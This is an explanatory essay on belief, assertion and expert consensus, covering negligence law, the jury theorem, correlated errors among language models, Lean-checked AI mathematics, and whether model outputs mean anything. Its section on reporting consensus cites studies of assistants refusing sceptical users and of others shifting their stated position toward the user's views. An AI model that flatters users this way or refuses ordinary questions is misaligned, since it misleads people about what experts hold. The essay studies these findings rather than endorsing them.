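A forecast makes the claim "It will stay dry today" 95 per cent likely. If someone who leaves a coat at home gains 1 when it stays dry and loses 4 when it rains, the claim must be more than 80 per cent likely to justify leaving the coat, so the forecast is good enough. A roofer who starts work today might gain 1 if it stays dry but lose 99 to water damage if it rains. The roofer's threshold is 99 per cent, so the same forecast is not good enough. Similarly, a test that deducts points for wrong answers sets a level of confidence below which it is better not to answer.

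Philosophers disagree about what the stakes change. DeRose thinks that the standard for "knowing" varies with the conversation, so the person with the coat may count as knowing that it will stay dry when the roofer does not. Sanford Goldberg thinks that the norm of assertion itself varies with what the participants can expect of one another. It often requires knowledge, but reasonable belief is enough in some conversations, and even knowledge may not be enough in others. A simpler view is that the stakes affect only what people should do, since the forecast is equally good evidence of dry weather for both of them.

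A language model often doesn't know why someone is asking. The simpler view suggests that it can report a 95 per cent chance of dry weather and let the roofer apply their own threshold. If it replies "It will stay dry", it has chosen a threshold for the roofer.

### The reasonable person in law

Courts in England and America have long judged whether people acted reasonably, and doing one's best may not be enough. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a farmer built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages and ignored warnings that it might catch fire. It did catch fire, and he argued that he had honestly used his own judgment. The court held him to the standard of a person of ordinary prudence, whom lawyers now call the reasonable person. Someone who falls below this standard and harms a person to whom they owe a duty of care may be liable for negligence.

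The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard. A precaution is required if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose an adviser can check a figure for $20, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the figure is wrong and will cost a client $5,000. The expected loss is $100, so not checking would be negligent. If the client could lose only $500, the expected loss would be $10 and skipping the check would be reasonable.

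The law also separates honest statements from reasonable ones. In *Derry v. Peek* (1889), the directors of a tramway company told investors that it had the right to use steam power. They believed this, but the company still needed official consent and didn't get it. The House of Lords held that a false statement is not fraud if the speaker honestly believes it, even if the belief is careless. The next year, Parliament made directors liable for false statements in a prospectus unless they had reasonable grounds to believe them. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964), the Lords accepted that people who give careless information can be liable to those who rely on it. An adviser who took proper care and was still wrong is not negligent, which is close to Lackey's verdict on the misled traveller. Researchers have adapted the idea to AI. They call a statement a "negligent falsehood" if it is unacceptably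 likely to be false and the system could feasibly have recognised this.

Standards of proof change with the stakes too. In most civil cases a claim must be more likely true than not, whereas a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the formula for stakes gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91 per cent, although courts generally refuse to name a figure.

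Probability alone may not be enough to prove a claim in court, as L. Jonathan Cohen argued with an imaginary rodeo. A thousand people attend but only 499 have paid, so each of them is 50.1 per cent likely to have sneaked in. If that were enough proof, the organisers could sue all thousand and win every time, although 499 of the judgments would be wrong. As with the lottery ticket, the statistics include nothing specific to any one person.

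### How people tell facts from opinions

In everyday arguments, people often decide whether a statement is "a fact" or "just an opinion" before they consider the evidence. The Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (2018) asked 5,035 American adults to classify statements as factual or opinion. It defined a factual statement as one that objective evidence could prove or disprove, whether or not it was accurate, and an opinion as one based on the values and beliefs of the person expressing it. By this definition, the false claim "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is a factual statement.

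There were five statements of each kind, and two borderline ones that the researchers analysed separately. A majority of people classified at least three of the five correctly in each set, but half would do that by guessing. About a quarter got most or all of them wrong. Political loyalty affected the answers. Among Democrats, 89 per cent recognised "President Barack Obama was born in the United States" as factual, compared with 63 per cent of Republicans. But Democrats were also more likely to classify as factual the opinion that a $15 minimum wage "is essential for the health of the U.S. economy", by 37 per cent to 17 per cent.

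A 2019 survey by the polling company YouGov, which *Fact-opinion differentiation* analyses, repeated the ten statements and added two. On the original ten, the average score was 64.6 per cent, compared with Pew's 69.3. Some of the results were:

| Statement | Type | Correct in 2018 | Correct in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other developed country spends as much per person on health care as the U.S. | factual | 76% | 78% |
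| Immigrants who are in the U.S. illegally have some rights under the Constitution | factual | 54% | 54% |
| Democracy is the greatest form of government | opinion | 69% | 58% |
| The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old | factual | not asked | 26% |

Nearly half of the respondents did no better than chance over all twelve statements. People who knew more about politics made fewer random mistakes but about as many partisan ones, and those with the strongest feelings for one party and against the other were the most likely to think that their own side had the facts. Some of this may be people cheering for their party rather than real confusion. Graham and Yair examine this possibility in *Less Partisan but No More Competent*. As the title suggests, reducing such cheering makes people's answers less partisan but not more accurate. The difficulty extends beyond the United States. In *That’s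 just, like, your opinion*, a survey in ten European countries, people had considerable trouble classifying six statements about the European Union.

One weakness of the tests is that some statements don't fit either category. Pew classed as factual the statement that ISIS lost "a significant portion" of its territory in 2017, but the YouGov analysis concedes that this is borderline because people can disagree about what is significant. "Raising the minimum wage does not reduce employment" is also a factual statement by Pew's definition, but nobody can yet settle it to everyone's satisfaction, and calling it an opinion may be a clumsy way of saying that it is unsettled.

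Nearly three quarters of respondents called a statement about the age of the Earth an opinion, though it is a factual claim. The researchers suspect that many of them thought something like "that's wrong, but people are entitled to believe it". Pew similarly found that people who mistook a factual statement for an opinion usually disagreed with it. A rater who thinks this way could accept a language model's false answer as a point of view.

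## What expert consensus is worth as evidence

Most people who believe that bacteria cause stomach ulcers rely on doctors for that belief, and they trust it more because nearly all doctors agree. Expert consensus is agreement on a question among nearly all the people recognised as competent to answer it. One might hold that consensus makes a claim true, or only that it is evidence for the claim.

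### Consensus as a definition of truth

Agreement makes some claims true. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto, so astronomers now correctly say that Pluto is not a planet. The vote changed only the meaning of the word. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is also true because people chose it as the capital. But the causes of ulcers don't depend on what doctors agree on.

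C. S. Peirce came closest to defending consensus as a definition of truth in general. *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) identifies truth with the opinion that everyone who investigates is fated to agree on in the end. That end may be a long way off, and the doctors of 1970 had reached only an early stage of inquiry. On this view, an actual consensus is wrong if further research would overturn it.

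The coin that nobody looks at is a problem for this view too, because it may leave investigators no evidence to agree on. Peirce raised such cases himself and replied that nobody can be sure a question would stay unanswered if inquiry went on long enough. That may be a good attitude for a scientist, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence.

Peirce's explanation of why investigators agree also raises a problem for him. He thought they end up agreeing because the same real things affect all of them. Doctors, for example, came to agree about ulcers because the bacteria were in the samples. But if the bacteria explain the agreement, the claim about them was true before anyone agreed. The agreement is then an effect of the truth, which is a reason to treat the agreement as evidence.

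### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 how strong this evidence can be. Suppose that an odd number $n$ of people vote on a yes-or-no question, that each has the same probability $p$ of being right, and that their errors are independent, so that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The probability that the majority is right is

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

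With three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.432$. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648. More voters do better:

| Accuracy of each voter | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.247 | about 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.753 | about 0.98 |
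| 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.922 | over 0.99 |

The top row is a warning. If each voter is more often wrong than right, a larger group is more reliably wrong.

The theorem also lets us calculate how much a particular vote is worth. If the claim was as likely as not beforehand, a majority with a margin of $m$ votes has odds of $(p/(1-p))^m$ to 1 of being right. At an accuracy of 0.6, a vote of eight to two has a margin of six, and $1.5^6$ is about 11.4, so the probability that the majority is right is about 92 per cent. A vote of 53 to 47 has the same margin and so gives the same probability.

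These results depend heavily on independence. Suppose 101 doctors each repeat one of three textbooks, with 34 following the first, 34 the second and 33 the third. Each textbook has a 0.6 probability of being right, independently of the others. Any two of the groups form a majority, so most of the doctors are right whenever at least two textbooks are, which has a probability of 0.648, the same as for three independent voters. If all the doctors use one textbook, the probability is 0.6. Someone who mistook the doctors for 101 independent voters would calculate 0.98.

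A similar calculation works for numerical estimates. If $n$ estimates have equally large errors on average, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, then averaging them reduces random error only as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates would. With a correlation of only 0.1, 101 estimates are worth about nine, and no number of estimates is ever worth more than ten.

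People can also share evidence without copying one another, as travellers do when they read the same departure board. If the board lists the wrong gate, they will all go there, however carefully they read it. Franz Dietrich and Christian List showed in 2004 that if every juror sees the same evidence, a larger jury interprets it better, but its accuracy cannot exceed the probability that the evidence points to the right answer.

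### When agreement is good evidence

A layperson cannot usually judge the experts' arguments directly. Alvin Goldman, who also published the fake-barn example, listed five things a layperson can look at instead in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001):

- how each expert argues and answers the other side
- whether other experts agree
- what qualified judges, such as universities and licensing bodies, think of each expert
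- whether an expert has interests or biases that could explain the opinion
- how often the expert has been right before.

The last is often the most useful, because a layperson can check some predictions without knowing how the expert made them. For example, anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day.

Goldman argued that if a disciple would repeat whatever a guru says, true or false, the disciple's agreement adds no evidence. A second expert's agreement does add evidence, even if she isn't fully independent of the first, as long as she would be less likely to agree if the first were wrong. A doctor who learned about ulcers from a textbook, but would notice if her patients failed to recover, meets this condition to some extent.

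In *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), Boaz Miller asks when shared knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus, since experts may also agree because of common interests, pressure or luck. He proposes three conditions that make those other explanations less likely: the experts come from varied backgrounds, several kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion, and the experts share standards and concepts, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. The first and third conditions conflict somewhat, because people with very different training tend to use different concepts.

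In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), the historian Naomi Oreskes likewise argues that scientific consensus deserves trust when a diverse community has openly criticised the claim. In 2004 she had measured one such consensus by reading 928 abstracts of papers on climate change. About three quarters accepted that humans were causing recent warming, none rejected this, and the rest took no position. Abstracts are an imperfect measure of opinion because authors rarely restate what their readers already accept.

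Finnur Dellsén argued in 2018 that a little dissent can make a consensus better evidence. If dissenters lose their jobs, experts may agree only because they are afraid. If 5 experts in 100 disagree in public and suffer no penalty, the other 95 were probably free to disagree too. But each dissenter is also an expert who thinks the claim is false, so too much dissent weakens the evidence.

Peter Vickers offers a more exact criterion in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022). He thinks a scientific claim will almost certainly last if at least 95 per cent of the relevant scientists would call it an established fact, and if their community is large, international and diverse. Checking whether a claim passes requires asking the scientists. In June 2023 Vickers and his colleagues emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries and asked how far they agreed that science had put it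 beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. They received 6,807 replies. The survey shows that such polls are feasible, but about two thirds of those invited did not answer, and many who did were not specialists in viruses. Someone must decide whose opinion is relevant, and a different choice could move a claim across the 95 per cent line.

### Three cases where experts changed their minds

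Before the 1980s most experts blamed stomach ulcers on habits, genes or stress. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* mentions that some blamed stress from bad parenting. In 1982 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, working in Perth, grew the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* from patients' stomach samples. Doctors had long assumed that bacteria could not live in stomach acid, partly because the American physician E. D. Palmer had examined over a thousand samples in 1954, using a staining method that could easily miss bacteria, and found none. Many doctors were relying on a single source for this belief.

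The evidence on acid was better, because drugs that reduced acid healed ulcers, though the ulcers often came back when patients stopped taking them. The claim that acid plays a part, which is still accepted, therefore met Miller's condition about converging evidence. The claim that stress was the main cause met it much less well, but was not completely wrong. A Danish study by Susan Levenstein and colleagues (2015) found that people under more stress developed more ulcers whether or not they carried the bacterium.

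In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. He pointed to matching coastlines, rocks and fossils, but he had no good explanation of what moved the continents. He also thought Greenland was moving by metres a year, when the real speed is a few centimetres at most. Most American geologists rejected continental drift for decades, and Oreskes argues that their views about proper method had much to do with it. Geologists elsewhere were often more sympathetic, including Alexander du Toit in South Africa and Arthur Holmes in Britain, so the rejection was never a consensus of the kind Vickers requires. Magnetic patterns in the sea floor persuaded most geologists in the 1960s.

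On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization tweeted, as a "FACT", that COVID-19 is not airborne. Many infection-control specialists then believed that respiratory viruses travel mainly in large droplets that soon fall to the ground. Aerosol specialists knew that people also breathe out many smaller droplets that hang in the air. In July 2020, 239 scientists supported an appeal to take airborne spread seriously, and in 2021 the organization acknowledged that people could catch the virus this way.

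None of Miller's conditions held. The official advice relied mostly on one profession, different kinds of evidence had had little time to accumulate, and the two groups did not share a vocabulary. Hospital staff used "airborne" in a way that suggested a disease like measles and a particular set of precautions, while physicists used it to describe how particles move. The organization did not publish agreed terms until 2024. An official body had also stated a disputed claim as fact, so anyone who read this as a report of expert consensus would have overestimated how much experts agreed.

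Each case lacked at least one condition, which is encouraging for Miller and Vickers, but hindsight makes this test too easy to pass. Someone who already knows that a consensus failed can nearly always find a flaw in it. In a fair test, researchers would choose the cases first, have people rate them without knowing how they turned out, and count how many well-rated consensuses later collapsed.

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* reports an argument by Richard Shiffrin and colleagues that people generally have to trust expert consensus where one exists, in history and archaeology as well as in science. A patient in 1970 who doubted the consensus on ulcers would have been right to do so, but would have had no way to find out that *Helicobacter* bacteria were a cause.

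### How language models report a consensus

Pretraining fits a language model to its training text, where the number of documents that contain a claim may differ greatly from the number of experts who accept it. Experts can change their minds within ten years while a century of older documents stays online. They also rarely write down what they all take for granted. In *Large language models and scientific discourse*, Collins and Thorne give the example of gravitational-wave physicists who chose to ignore a fringe paper, relying largely on knowledge they had picked up by talking to one another.

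*Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) tested language models in the same field by asking about a strange signal and the detectors that might pick it up. Most answers were bland descriptions of how the detectors work. Some proposed things that anyone on the experiment would know are impossible, such as turning a detector several kilometres long. When the researchers biased language models towards fringe papers, the models contradicted the consensus as fluently as they had repeated it.

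The record is better on well-known questions. In *Consensus machines* (2025), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather applies the title to language models and notes that users of the social network X who ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, scientific questions often get answers they were not hoping for. In *Silicon Experts* (2026), Gürdal and Torul tested 15 language models on 885 propositions that a panel of leading economists had judged between 2011 and 2026. The models mostly leaned the same way as the economists, but they did worse where the economists were divided. That weakness is serious for a claim like "Raising the minimum wage does not reduce employment", because the panel split about evenly in 2013 on a similar question about low-skilled workers. A language model that reported a consensus either way would be wrong about the economists, whatever the truth about employment.

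Medical studies have found a similar pattern. *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* found that language models ranked items in roughly the same order as an international group of experts. But the models tended to endorse everything, so they could not reliably separate the items the experts accepted from those they disputed. In *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, language models matched an expert panel's first choice of treatment for early breast cancer 54 to 64 per cent of the time. In cases with more than two options, counting either of the top two choices as a match raised this to 77 to 89 per cent. The panel was judging cases with no obvious answer, so an individual specialist would also have differed from it fairly often.

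Language models exaggerate the findings of single studies too. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) examined nearly 5,000 summaries and found that most models stated broader conclusions than the original papers, even when told to be accurate. The newer models were worse. *Generics in science communication* found that language models rated scientific conclusions more highly than either laypeople or experts. A reader could therefore mistake a tentative finding for an established one.

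A language model may describe expert opinion differently depending on who is asking. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) asked several assistants about vaccine safety on behalf of users with different views, and scored each answer from 0 (anti-vaccine) to 10 (the consensus position). Google's Gemma refused to answer strongly sceptical users 47 per cent of the time. When it did answer sceptical users, it averaged about 8, compared with at least 9.9 for everyone else. Grok never refused, but it shifted its position towards the user's on both vaccines and climate, which qualifies Hausfather's observation. A single automated judge gave all the vaccine scores, so small differences between assistants mean little.

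*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found the opposite tendency in some small models. When the user sounded highly sceptical, Llama-3.1-8B asserted the climate consensus about three times as strongly, Qwen2.5-7B asserted it moderately more strongly, and Mistral-7B hardly changed. Correcting a sceptic can be sensible because the correction is more relevant to that person, but reporting experts as less confident to suit the sceptic is harder to defend.

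### When language models agree with one another

A user might put the same question to several language models and trust the answer if they agree. By the jury theorem, this would work well if the models' errors were independent, but the models learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that two models both got wrong. On one set of questions, two models would choose the same wrong answer 12.7 per cent of the time by chance, and every pair did so more often. On a second set, 97.5 per cent of pairs agreed more often than chance would predict. Models from the same developer were more likely to choose the same wrong answer, and so were more accurate models. As models improve, each makes fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors may be common to all of them.

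*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote. A majority vote of 15 language models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent. If 15 voters made independent errors on yes-or-no questions and each was right 70 per cent of the time, their majority would be right about 95 per cent of the time. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote missed some of these answers because the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

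The loss is even larger for rough numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different small models. By the formula for correlated estimates, 30 such models are worth $30/(1+29 \times 0.591)$, or about 1.65 independent ones. Averaging repeated answers from a single model removes their independent scatter, but the model's average may still be far from the truth.

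Language models that judge other models' answers also share blind spots. In an example, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes ten judges who prefer one answer by eight votes to two, when three of the eight have the same blind spot. If each judge were right 60 per cent of the time, eight votes to two would make the preferred answer about 92 per cent likely to be better. Counting the three as one vote makes the result six to two and lowers the likelihood to about 84 per cent.

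Discussion between models doesn't make them independent either. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 human group discussions of a logic puzzle, replacing each person with a language model that started from that person's initial answer. In the two fairest comparisons, the groups of models reached full agreement more often than the people did, by 34 to 44 percentage points, and their agreement did not indicate whether they were right.

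*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more favourable to consensus. It found that agreement between different models could identify correct solutions to science problems better than a system trained to score each step of the reasoning. On six problems, every model gave the same answer, but it differed from the answer key. Two of these answers were right but in an unexpected format. The other four were errors caused by a convention or assumption that the models shared. The kind of question probably explains much of the difference from the Colombian result. When a problem has many possible wrong answers, careless mistakes seldom coincide, so agreement is evidence that an answer is correct. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, and one of them is often tempting, so models can more easily agree on a wrong answer.

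Disagreement between models is easier to interpret than agreement. Jordanova (2026) asked five leading models to rate 997 real claims that users had sent to a fact-checking platform, and the models did not all agree on 63 per cent of them. On 23 per cent, the two most distant ratings were at least two steps apart on a five-step scale from true to false. At least one of those ratings must be wrong, so a user has a clear reason to check. The study comes from the platform itself, which has an interest in showing that one model is not enough. *AI-assisted assessment of the IFSO consensus on obesity management medications* put 31 expert statements to 11 language models but did not count the models as 11 independent samples, because several shared designs or training text. A user who finds that five chatbots agree should likewise not count them as five independent sources.

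### Claims that run ahead of the experts

Sometimes there is no consensus on a language model's claim because no expert has had time to examine it. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from a model it had not released. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, so the model evidently failed on most of them. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent.

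Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A successful check establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions in the file, so nobody needs to count the experts who accept it or ask whether their errors are independent.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Suppose someone writing Lean code mistakenly defines "prime" as "odd". Lean will then accept proofs that 17 and 15 are prime. The statement "15 is prime" is true under that interpretation of "prime", but not under the intended one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests language models on open mathematical problems, therefore trusts a Lean proof only if the problem was formalised correctly.

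In two reported cases, a proof checked in Lean did not match the written work it accompanied. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In November OpenAI claimed to have found the exact theoretical limit on how fast computers can multiply large grids of numbers. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a Russian news report, notes that the Lean proof covers only methods that never divide, while the paper's claim allows division. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" might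 wrongly assume that the proof covered the broader claim.

On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that two classes of algebraic calculation, VP and VNP, are different, which theorists had conjectured since 1979. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof passed three independently written proof-checking programs, though no full review by mathematicians was yet on record. The three programs are unlikely to contain the same bug, so their agreement is good evidence that the proof is valid. But all three checked the proof against the same formal statement, and if that statement didn't correctly express the conjecture, they would still pass the proof.

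The October manuscripts without a Lean proof have weaker support. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's explanation that an internal audit found the errors, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts for the three withdrawals.

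At the end of November, Infobae reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Both expectations can be reasonable, as with the textbook in the preface paradox.

Lean also does not show whether a result is new, who deserves credit or whether anyone can learn from it. After an earlier OpenAI result, the mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that two recent human-written papers had already brought the problem closer to a solution, and that OpenAI's press release had seemed to ignore them. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October texts AI slop, although another mathematician found that the ones he read cited earlier work better.

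Some experts now accept proofs that they cannot fully follow. Scott Aaronson wrote that he had done so with a proof, found with an Anthropic model, of a conjecture about quantum computers named after him. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that he considers the proof correct, and mentions the Lean version and an explanation by leading researchers. His position resembles a layperson's, except that he is well placed to judge whether the formal statement matches the conjecture he had in mind.

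A machine-checked proof can also contradict what experts believe. Since 1999 computer scientists have widely assumed the exponential time hypothesis. It implies that for certain satisfiability problems, even the best algorithm's running time in the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of simple sentences. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that hundreds of papers depend on it. In October 2026 OpenAI published a disproof with a Lean version. Two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, are examining the disproof with Ryan Williams of MIT, and they have stressed that their involvement does not certify the result. Experts had believed the hypothesis mainly because every attempt to find an algorithm that avoids this growth had failed. Those failures were reasonable evidence, but a valid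 proof outweighs them if its Lean statement really expresses the negation of the hypothesis.

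## Whether a language model's output can be true or false

Anyone who checks a language model's answer, against expert opinion or anything else, assumes that the answer can be right or wrong. Some philosophers deny this. They don't think the answers are all false. They think the answers are not truth-apt, meaning capable of being true or false, just as a sneeze is not. One can put the sceptical argument in three premises:

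1. Only meaningful assertions are true or false.
2. Words are meaningful only if they refer to things in the world, or if someone intends to communicate something with them.
3. A language model's words do not refer to anything, and the model does not intend to communicate anything.

If the argument works, DeepSeek-V3 made no mistake about Adam Kalai when it gave his birthday as 3 July, because the name in its output did not refer to him. A sceptic who accepts this argument therefore can't complain that language models produce falsehoods.

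The premise that a sentence must be asserted to be true or false is doubtful even for human speech. When someone says "If stress causes stomach ulcers, a holiday may help", the clause "stress causes stomach ulcers" is true or false, although the speaker doesn't assert it. A sentence therefore needs a meaning to be true or false, but nobody has to assert it.

### Reference

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known argument that language models lack meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey. These intents concern things outside language, such as a window that someone wants open. Because text contains only the expressions, Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn the relation.

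They illustrate this with two people, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and exchange messages by underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often sent that in response to similar messages. A finds the reply meaningful, but only because she assumes that whoever sent it meant something. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with sticks.

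Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, an early language model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models can give sensible advice about bears, so a system that learns from enough text can do more than the story suggests. But A could still be doing all the interpreting, so this doesn't settle whether the system's words mean anything. The argument also applies only to systems trained solely to predict text, and developers now train many models on images, human ratings and the results of running code as well.

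Even if a language model can't learn what its words refer to, the words may still refer. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue for this possibility in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* by comparing ants with a student called Luke. The ants accidentally leave a trail in the sand that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke texts those words to a friend. He has only ever read one sentence about Peano, and it wrongly credited Peano with Gödel's proof. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano.

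Luke's knowledge can't explain why his word refers to Peano, because his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Mandelkern and Linzen's explanation is that Luke picked up the name from a community whose use of it traces back to Peano. Philosophers call this view externalism, because it holds that something outside the speaker's mind determines what a word refers to. Hilary Putnam gives a similar example. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but when they point at an elm and say "This is a beech", they are wrong, because their word "beech" refers to the kind of tree that experts call a beech.

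A language model's training text has the same kind of history. If a model trained on Luke's sentence outputs it, "Peano" refers to Peano, provided that the model belongs to the community that uses the name. Mandelkern and Linzen find no convincing reason to exclude the model, but don't claim to have proved that it belongs. They end with the example of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through a text screen. If Izzy learned to converse normally, most people would accept that his words refer to things he has never seen. The example shows that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. It is less clear that the example carries over to language models, since a sceptic can say that we include Izzy in the community because he is a person with a mind.

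### Intention

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept externalism but argue that words also need a speaker's intentions to have meaning. In their main example, Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment in a window for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she means the equipment. Hattangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call her statement false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though all her hearers understood it differently. They don't test this prediction, and the experiments about Maria and the party suggest the result would depend on the wording of the question.

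They extend the point to words that are not ambiguous in this way. Sounds and marks could mean anything, and only conventions attach them to particular meanings. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain, so something must determine which convention applies, and they argue that the speaker's intentions do. These intentions can be implicit, as in a child who uses words correctly but couldn't explain what a convention is.

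Hattangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model could not have implicit intentions. Software first splits text into tokens chosen for efficiency, not meaning, and gives "bat" the same numerical code whether it means the animal or the equipment. Training then teaches the model to predict tokens. They conclude that any beliefs the model might have are about which tokens tend to occur together.

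The first of these points is weaker than it looks, because the shared code is only the model's input. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) notes that current language models compute different internal representations of "bank" in texts about rivers and texts about finance. Hattangadi and Schoubye could reply that a model can distinguish two uses of a word without intending either. That reply would rest mainly on the claim about training, and experiments on a model's internal activations can help determine what it comes to represent through training.

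The two sides also disagree about how much intention is needed. Hattangadi and Schoubye cite Saul Kripke, a founder of externalism, who held that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark doesn't intend this. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that some implicit intention to follow the community's usage may be necessary, and leave open whether language models can have one. They also warn against setting a higher standard for machines than for children.

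Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever try to explain reference without intentions. They propose that a name used by a system refers to the main causal source of the information the system received under that name in training. Hattangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer were the main source, a chatbot that told a customer called Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. This is a serious problem for a theory based only on training, but a theory could also take into account the conversation, in which the name came from the customer's own record.

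Another proposal compares outputs to photocopies. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has a meaning, although the copier intends nothing, because it preserves what Carson meant. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggest that a language model's output inherits meaning in a similar way, because the process that produces it is sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that if people had always written the same sentences but meant wildly different things by them, training would have produced exactly the same model and outputs. They conclude that the process must be sensitive to patterns in text and not to meaning.

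An externalist can accept this result. If the name "Peano" had always belonged to Gödel, Luke would have read and typed the same sentence, and the same things would have happened inside him, but his word would have referred to Gödel instead.

### Inference and commitment

Robert Brandom's inferentialism rejects the second premise. It explains a claim's meaning by what supports it, what follows from it and what it rules out, under norms that speakers enforce on one another. For example, "This apple is green" rules out "This apple is red", and someone who doesn't recognise this hasn't understood the words. Arai and Tsugawa think this account suits language models, which learn how sentences relate to one another and have no sensory perception.

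Hattangadi and Schoubye object that following the right pattern isn't enough for meaning. The rules for "and" let one infer "A and B" from A together with B, and each of them from "A and B". An electrical circuit that switches on only when both its inputs are on has the same structure, but nothing in it means "and". *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* makes a related criticism from within inferentialism, arguing that people learn a language by responding to its norms as norms, whereas training gives a model only statistical associations.

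Arai and Tsugawa also propose a consensus theory of truth for language models, in which human raters' feedback determines which outputs are correct. They base it on Brandom, who ties truth to what speakers commit themselves to, and on raters' role in telling a conversational model which outputs are acceptable. But they acknowledge that people can easily distort what a model learns. If developers replaced every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably repeat the false claim. If raters then approved the answer, the theory would have to count it as correct. Other attempts to define truth by agreement have the same problem.

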